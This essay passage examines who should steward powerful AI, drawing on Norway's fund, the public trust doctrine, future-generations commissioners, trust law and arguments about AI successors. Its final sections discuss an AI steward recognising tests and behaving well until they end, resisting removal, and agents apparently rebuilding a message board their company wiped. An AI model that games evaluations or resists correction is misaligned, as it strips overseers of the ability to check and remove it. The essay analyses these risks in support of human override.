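- The central bank manages the fund under a mandate from the finance ministry, so ministers don't choose individual shares.
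- The fund invests only abroad, so a minister cannot use it to rescue a factory in his constituency.
- It may not own more than 10 per cent of the voting shares in any listed company.
- Under a guideline that parliament supports, governments should spend only the fund's expected real return, now about 3 per cent a year, averaged over time.
- An ethics council can recommend excluding a company, and the central bank's board makes and publishes the decision.

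The fund also publishes its voting intentions five days before each shareholders' meeting. In 2025 it opposed Elon Musk's trillion-dollar pay package at Tesla, but shareholders approved the package. A fund like this can put pressure on a developer but can rarely stop it.

Critics of the fund's decisions have forced it to respond. In August 2025, after a newspaper revealed that the fund owned part of an Israeli company that serviced fighter jet engines, the finance minister ordered a review, and the fund sold its shares in eleven Israeli companies. That November, parliament suspended the ethical exclusions while it reconsidered the rules, partly because the existing rules might have forced the fund to sell its shares in large American technology companies. The suspension shows that the fund's safeguards depend on politicians' restraint, since parliament relaxed them when they threatened to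 become expensive. But the vote was public, so Norwegians can punish the parties at the next election.

### Which governments and which powers

| Power | Who can demand reasons | Who can impose consequences | Did they? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic | Courts and Congress | Courts, Congress and voters | One court blocked the wider ban; another upheld the narrower one |
| US stake in Intel | Congress | Congress and voters | Senators objected, but Congress had changed nothing by the end of 2025 |
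| Golden share in U.S. Steel | Congress, and a court if the company sued | The same, and voters | The company gave way without suing |
| China's special management shares | Party leaders | Party leaders | No outsider is known to have made them answer |
| Norway's fund | Parliament, auditors and the press | Parliament and voters | Yes, after public criticism |
| Anthropic's control of Claude | Its directors and trustees, and regulators on some questions | The same, and courts after a harm | Its trustees have not publicly reversed any decision |

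In a democracy with independent courts, a government is more accountable than a company when it acts through published rules. A law on testing models must pass through a legislature, applies to every developer, and has a public text that companies and citizens can challenge. Few company decisions get that much scrutiny. Norway's sovereign wealth fund shows that governments can manage public income to a similar standard.

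The same government is much less accountable when it uses discretionary powers, such as a golden share or a threat to withhold contracts. A court can review a formal designation months later, but most pressure applied in private phone calls will never reach a court, because companies that depend on the government would rather give in than sue. A democratic government may be little more accountable than a founder when it uses these powers, and it can harm a company far more than a founder can harm a critic.

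The case for government control is weakest for secret military and intelligence uses of AI. Voters can't judge these uses, courts tend to defer to the government, and evidence of mistakes may stay classified for decades. A developer's right to refuse is most valuable in these cases, even though the developer isn't accountable to anyone for how it uses that right.

A one-party state is less accountable than a private company in a democracy. Customers can leave the company, employees can speak to the press, and a court or legislature can overrule it. But elections alone don't make a government accountable. A weak democracy may protect its citizens little better than a one-party state if its leaders control the judges and broadcasters.

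None of these controllers answers to people abroad, and even the surveillance limit that Anthropic defended protects only Americans.

In the United States, the best way to resolve the dispute is for Congress to decide when the military may use AI to kill people or monitor American citizens. Elected lawmakers would then set the limits, which would answer the complaint about unelected executives, and no supplier would risk punishment for insisting on them. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. Until Congress passes such a law, the limits will depend on what each company can negotiate with a customer that can also punish it.

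## Acting for future generations

When Congress passes a law, it answers to people who can vote in American elections now. If births continue at about 130 million a year, more people will be born in the next 80 years than are alive today, and none of them can vote on what anyone does with AI in 2026. They also can't buy shares in a developer, sue it or complain about it.

Future generations have some indirect protection, because parents care about their grandchildren and the owner of a young forest thinks about what later buyers will pay for it. But this protection is weaker for people further in the future. An investor who discounts the future at 5 per cent a year would pay no more than about $7.6 billion today to prevent $1 trillion of damage a century from now. Most politicians also face an election long before such damage would occur.

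Someone alive today therefore has to act for people who haven't been born yet, as the aunt acts for her niece. The niece can check the accounts when she turns eighteen, but people born in 2126 will never meet their stewards.

### The harbour that Illinois gave away

In 1869, the Illinois legislature gave a railway company more than 1,000 acres of the bed of Lake Michigan, including nearly all of Chicago's harbour. The legislature repealed the grant four years later, but the company claimed it still owned the land. In *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the state by four votes to three.

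The court held that a state owns the land under its navigable waters in trust for the people, who use the water for trade and fishing. This differs from how it owns land it means to sell. It may grant a small parcel for a wharf if the public loses nothing substantial, but it may not give up control of a whole harbour. A harbour's needs change, so the legislature "could not give away nor sell the discretion of its successors". The court admitted that it knew of no earlier case in which judges had struck down such a grant.

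This reasoning became the main American source of the public trust doctrine, but for decades it had little effect. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lakefront and the Public Trust Doctrine*, Illinois courts treated the legislature as the trustee and deferred to it for about 75 years. For example, after U.S. Steel illegally enlarged a mill by dumping slag in the lake, the legislature granted the company 234 acres of lakebed in 1909.

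Joseph Sax, a law professor, revived the doctrine in *The Public Trust Doctrine in Natural Resource Law* (1970). He wanted courts to be sceptical whenever a government turned a public resource over to narrower private uses. *The Public Trust Doctrine Fifty Years After Sax* (Blumm and Schwartz, 2021) describes a case he studied closely, in which a Massachusetts agency leased about half of a 9,000-acre state park to a ski developer. The court cancelled the lease because the legislature had never plainly authorised it. Later courts extended the doctrine to beaches and groundwater, and some read it as a duty to preserve resources for future generations.

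Critics of the public trust doctrine think judges have used it to take over decisions that belong to elected politicians. *Why Liberating the Public Trust Doctrine Is Bad for the Public* (Huffman, 2015) describes the doctrine's expansion as an attempt to get around political compromise and property rights. A federal appeals court has held that the doctrine doesn't bind the federal government. Blumm and Schaffer (2015) dispute that ruling in *The Federal Public Trust Doctrine*.

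The doctrine would be hard to apply directly to AI models, because private companies built them and no state ever held them for the public. But the rule about successors fits AI well. A government that gave a developer a licence that no later government could revoke, or gave a council of stewards permanent authority over AI, would repeat what Illinois did in 1869.

### Trustee and beneficiary at once

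In *The Planetary Trust* (1984), the international lawyer Edith Brown Weiss argued that each generation holds the Earth's natural and cultural resources in trust for later ones. Each generation is also a beneficiary, so it may use these resources itself.

United Nations University's *Alternative approaches to intergenerational equity* considers what a generation would want if it did not know when in history it would live. Such a generation would want the planet in at least as good a condition as earlier generations had it, and comparable access to its resources. From this, the paper derives duties to conserve the planet's quality, people's access to it, and the range of options open to later generations.

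She explains the difference between quality and options using the example of an investment fund that owns shares in two energy companies and a computer company. If the trustee moves everything into one oil company, the fund may keep its value but lose its variety. Similarly, a steward who used advanced AI to run every country under one excellent system might improve life everywhere, but nobody could then compare that system with another.

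Conserving options is a practical standard for a steward because it doesn't require predicting what people in 2100 will want. In *Marshalling the Planetary Trust* (2024), Weiss extends the trust to threats from AI.

However, a trustee who is also a beneficiary has a conflict of interest. If the aunt owned half the house, she might put off fixing the roof until her niece had to pay for it. Weiss says that when one generation damages the planet, later ones must repair it, and can use long-term bonds to spread the cost. Repair could work for a polluted river, but not for an irreversible decision about AI.

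Courts can restrain the living trustees to some extent. According to Weiss, national courts in more than 20 countries have considered the interests of future generations. In 2014, for example, India's Supreme Court made mining in Goa conditional on a trust fund for future generations. But living people have to bring these cases. A ten-year-old who sued over AI could speak more convincingly for people living in the next few decades than for people living in 2200.

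### What Wales and Israel achieved

Some countries have created a public office to represent future generations. The Israeli parliament set up its Commission for Future Generations in 2001, with a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, as commissioner. He could demand information from ministries and comment on bills in most fields other than defence and foreign affairs. He could also ask for time to prepare his comments, which gave him bargaining power because he could delay a bill that its sponsors wanted to pass quickly.

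Shoham's term ended in 2006. Parliament never replaced him, and it abolished the commission in 2010. Critics had objected to its cost and to an unelected official interfering in lawmaking.

The Welsh commissioner, whose post dates from a 2015 law, has much weaker powers. The law requires ministers, councils and other public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The commissioner can review how they do this and make recommendations, but she cannot delay a bill or overrule anyone. Public bodies must either follow her recommendations or publicly explain why they won't.

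The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a plan to spend more than £1 billion on a motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. Her influence on the decision is hard to judge, because the first minister cited the road's cost and its effect on the environment, and environmental groups had fought the plan for years. The law has been less useful in court. When campaigners relied on it to challenge a school's closure, a judge found its duties too general to enforce in that way.

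Israel's commission worked for about five years, while the Welsh office has lasted for more than ten. Two cases can't show that strong offices always fail, but a strong office might fail because it makes enemies when it stops things, and some of those enemies control its budget. Politicians can tolerate a weaker office more easily because they can ignore it.

This is awkward for AI, because the power to delay a release is one of the most useful powers a guardian of future generations could have. A constitution could protect the guardian's office from abolition, but that would also make a bad office hard to remove.

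### Strong enough to fix the future

The main objection to stewards for future generations is that a steward powerful enough to protect the future could also permanently limit it. To stop every dangerous training run in the world, a steward would have to monitor all the large data centres and be able to overrule governments. It could use the same powers to stop its critics from building AI of their own, or to prevent anyone from replacing it.

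A trustworthy steward body may not stay trustworthy. If it has a 3 per cent chance each year of ceasing to be trustworthy, the chance that it is still trustworthy after two years is 0.97 × 0.97, or about 94 per cent. After 30 years, the chance is 0.97³⁰, or about 40 per cent. Nobody knows the real yearly risk, so the table shows three possibilities.

| Yearly chance of ceasing to be trustworthy | Still sound after 10 years | After 30 years | After 100 years |
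|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 3% | 74% | 40% | 5% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |

These figures are for a body that nobody can replace. Suppose instead that whenever the body is unsound, other people have a one-in-three chance each year of noticing and replacing it with a sound one. At a yearly risk of 3 per cent, the chance that a sound body is in charge in year 30 rises from 40 to about 92 per cent. If only 87 per cent of the replacements were trustworthy, as in the better pool of the earlier selection example, the chance would still be about 91 per cent.

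But the power of removal does not prevent the first failure. There is still a 60 per cent chance that an unsound body will hold power at some point in those 30 years. With a one-in-three chance of replacement each year, it would stay in power for three years on average, which may be long enough to do something permanent.

Irreversible decisions need a separate safeguard, such as approval by two successive bodies. Sweden uses a similar rule for its constitution, which parliament can normally amend only by voting twice, with an election in between.

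Fixed terms help only if somebody else decides who serves next. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, but these do little on their own because the trustees themselves choose who serves next. A steward would have less reason to please her colleagues if she served a single long term and an outside body chose her successor. If terms ended in different years, no single government could fill every seat at once.

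A steward should also be removable mid-term. An outside court could suspend her while it heard the evidence, as long as she had no say over the judges' appointment or pay.

### How trust law limits the dead

Courts have long dealt with people who want to control their property after they die. Under the traditional English rule against perpetuities, it must become certain who is entitled to the property in a private trust within 21 years of the death of someone who was alive when the trust began. A grandfather could control his estate until his grandchildren grew up, but not indefinitely.

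Charitable trusts can last indefinitely, but courts can change their purposes. Francis Jackson, an American abolitionist, left money for a campaign against slavery. By the time a Massachusetts court ruled on his bequest in 1867, slavery was illegal throughout the country, so the court redirected the money towards educating people who had been enslaved.

A trust that controls AI could avoid some of these limits. Delaware has abolished its rule against perpetuities for most property other than land, and a purpose trust there can last indefinitely. English law lets the adult beneficiaries of a private trust end it if they all agree, but a trust for all of humanity could never be ended this way, because some of its beneficiaries would always be unborn.

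The founders of an AI trust should therefore include an expiry date. For example, the trust could end after 20 years unless an elected legislature renewed it after a public review. Each generation would have something like Locke's revocable trust, instead of living under an earlier generation's idea of a good steward.

The founders would also have to specify who takes control when the trust ends. If its powers passed to the company's largest shareholder, the legislature might renew a bad trust because it thought the shareholder would be worse.

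### Leaving the choice to others

Some people who expect a small group to gain enormous power from AI want that group to decide as little as possible. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), MIRI's Nate Soares accepts that a few people may have to use AI to prevent a catastrophe, because no competent worldwide collaboration exists to do it. But he thinks it would be a tragedy if they then fixed their own values in place, as it would have been if the Romans had done so 2,000 years ago.

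As in MIRI's 2017 strategy, Soares wants the group to first end the immediate danger, then pass the larger question to "some healthy process" that leaves room for moral growth. He is optimistic that humanity could find such a process once it was safe and had time to think. He also expects that people capable of making AI safe would tend to be willing to give up their power.

That second expectation is much weaker, because nobody has observed people in this position. Even sincere leaders could keep power for years by saying that the danger wasn't quite over or that the process wasn't yet healthy enough. Somebody outside the group would need to judge both questions and have the means to enforce the answers.

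One commenter objects that nobody yet knows whether worldwide collaboration is feasible. Rob Bensinger, who helped Soares with the essay, replies that there may be only one to five years between AI that matches the best human scientists and AI that none of them can match, which he thinks is too little time to build new international institutions slowly. The commenter answers that countries have negotiated arms control agreements in less than five years, and the New START treaty took about two. If Bensinger is right about the timing, governments would need to start negotiating well before the danger was obvious, or a small group might be the only one able to act in time.

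The philosopher William MacAskill also wants to keep options open. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he worries that advanced AI could make a ruler's values last indefinitely, because software can outlast any human and copies can replace whatever wears out. His ideal is a "long reflection", in which humanity first makes itself safe and then takes its time to work out what it values. He doubts this will happen in full, so he also supports modest steps, such as protecting free speech and letting societies try different ways of living.

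MacAskill acknowledges that preventing anyone from locking in the future may, paradoxically, require locking in some rules. For example, a ban on permanent rulers is useless if a ruler can repeal it.

Declining to decide is also a decision. If a steward waits a year to release a model that could cure a disease, some patients will die in the meantime. If a developer refuses to choose a model's values, the model will still pick some up from its training data and the behaviour its customers reward. A reader of Soares's essay raises an even harder case, that future people who are left free will also be free to torture. Someone who cares most about preventing suffering might want to forbid torture for ever.

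A steward can't avoid these choices by claiming to be neutral, but some are easier to reverse than others. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them and the company can't recall the copies. The steward should need much stronger reasons to publish the weights than to make a choice she can reverse, but she should also count the patients who would lose out if she waited.

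### Could an AI system be a steward?

The claim that control should go to whoever can be trusted with it could apply to AI systems as well as humans. An AI system might one day be more competent, honest and reliable than any founder, and it would have no shares to sell or relatives to favour. A system that never changed would also avoid the yearly risk of becoming untrustworthy, but any mistake in its original values would last as long as the system did.

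Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks AI or AI-enhanced humans will eventually take over from people as they are now. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued roughly as follows:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
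3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton suggests that people could see these systems as their offspring and try to give them good values, as parents do, without dictating how their lives should go.

The argument is a prediction about who will gain power, so it cannot show that they should have it. The last step is also doubtful, since the cleverest people don't run most countries. Although nobody speaks for all of humanity, rival governments have agreed to limit their weapons.

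Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research firm Emerj, argues on moral grounds that people should be glad to let a sufficiently capable and morally valuable AI determine the future of life. He calls such an AI a "worthy successor." In his view, conscious experience and the capacity to keep growing matter more than whether humans remain in charge. He does not expect the current race between developers to produce a worthy successor, and he supports international coordination.

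But a successor would inherit the house, whereas the aunt, as a steward, looks after it for her niece. If an AI had valuable experiences of its own, that might be a good reason to count it among the beneficiaries, but it wouldn't make the AI fit to be a trustee. Similarly, the niece's life matters as much as her aunt's, but she is still too young to manage the estate.

### Owning an AI and being its guardian

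An AI would also need some legal status to hold the office. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that society can assign separately. For example, a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for damage when the owner is out of reach. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and the local Māori people have a duty to act as its guardians. An AI could likewise be responsible for harm it caused without having the right to vote.

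These examples help distinguish owning an AI from being its guardian. A ship's owner can sell or scrap it for his own benefit, but a river's guardians must act for the river. A company that owned an AI steward could retrain it whenever the AI's decisions became expensive, so the company would still be in control. A guardian could have the power to correct the AI or shut it down, but no right to take its income or use it for private ends.

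The guardian of an AI steward would have a harder job than the guardian of a river, because she would need to protect the public from the AI as well as protect the AI from interference. She would also have to be trustworthy and removable, so putting an AI in charge would not avoid the problem of choosing people.

If an AI has no owner or guardian, there may be nobody answerable for it. Leibo and colleagues imagine a system that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running after its owner dies, and then harms someone. A court could seize the system's money or software. But the system, like a company, could not pay for a catastrophe that cost more than everything it had.

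### Checking and removing an AI steward

Testers could examine an AI much more thoroughly than a human candidate by running it through thousands of situations and studying its internal workings. But a capable system might recognise a test and behave well until it was over, like the coached candidates in the selection example. Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that methods for looking inside models can identify individual features but don't yet explain whole decisions.

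Rost applies six tests to a hypothetical superintelligent AI with authority over a limited set of problems, and finds that it fails four of them. He thinks better institutions might fix two of the failures, by keeping the AI within its authority and helping the arrangement survive a crisis. He suspects the other two need new political theory, because people could not understand the AI's reasons or effectively challenge a power that permanently outclassed them.

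His standard is demanding, since a proposal must pass all six tests to be adequate, and he admits that existing institutions don't fully do so. But he also identifies a problem that doesn't depend on how proposals score. Courts, legislatures and regulators normally act as separate checks, so one can catch what another misses. If nobody could tell when the AI had made a mistake, they would all miss it. In the 30-year example, the one-in-three chance of noticing an unsound steward would then shrink towards zero, and the power to remove it would be of little use.

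Removing an AI could be hard even if people knew it had gone wrong. They would have to find every copy, and the system might resist. OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board within days of the company wiping it, and they were much less capable than the AI Rost has in mind. If hospitals and power grids depended on the steward, people might also be afraid to switch it off.

Rost would require identifiable human institutions to have the authority to override the AI and to be able to do so with the abilities they already have. An AI could meet that condition if it did a job like the Welsh commissioner's. It could read every bill, forecast the effects on people in 2100 and publish objections that ministers had to answer. Ministers would still make the decisions, and parliament could replace the AI with another system if its forecasts turned out to be biased or careless.
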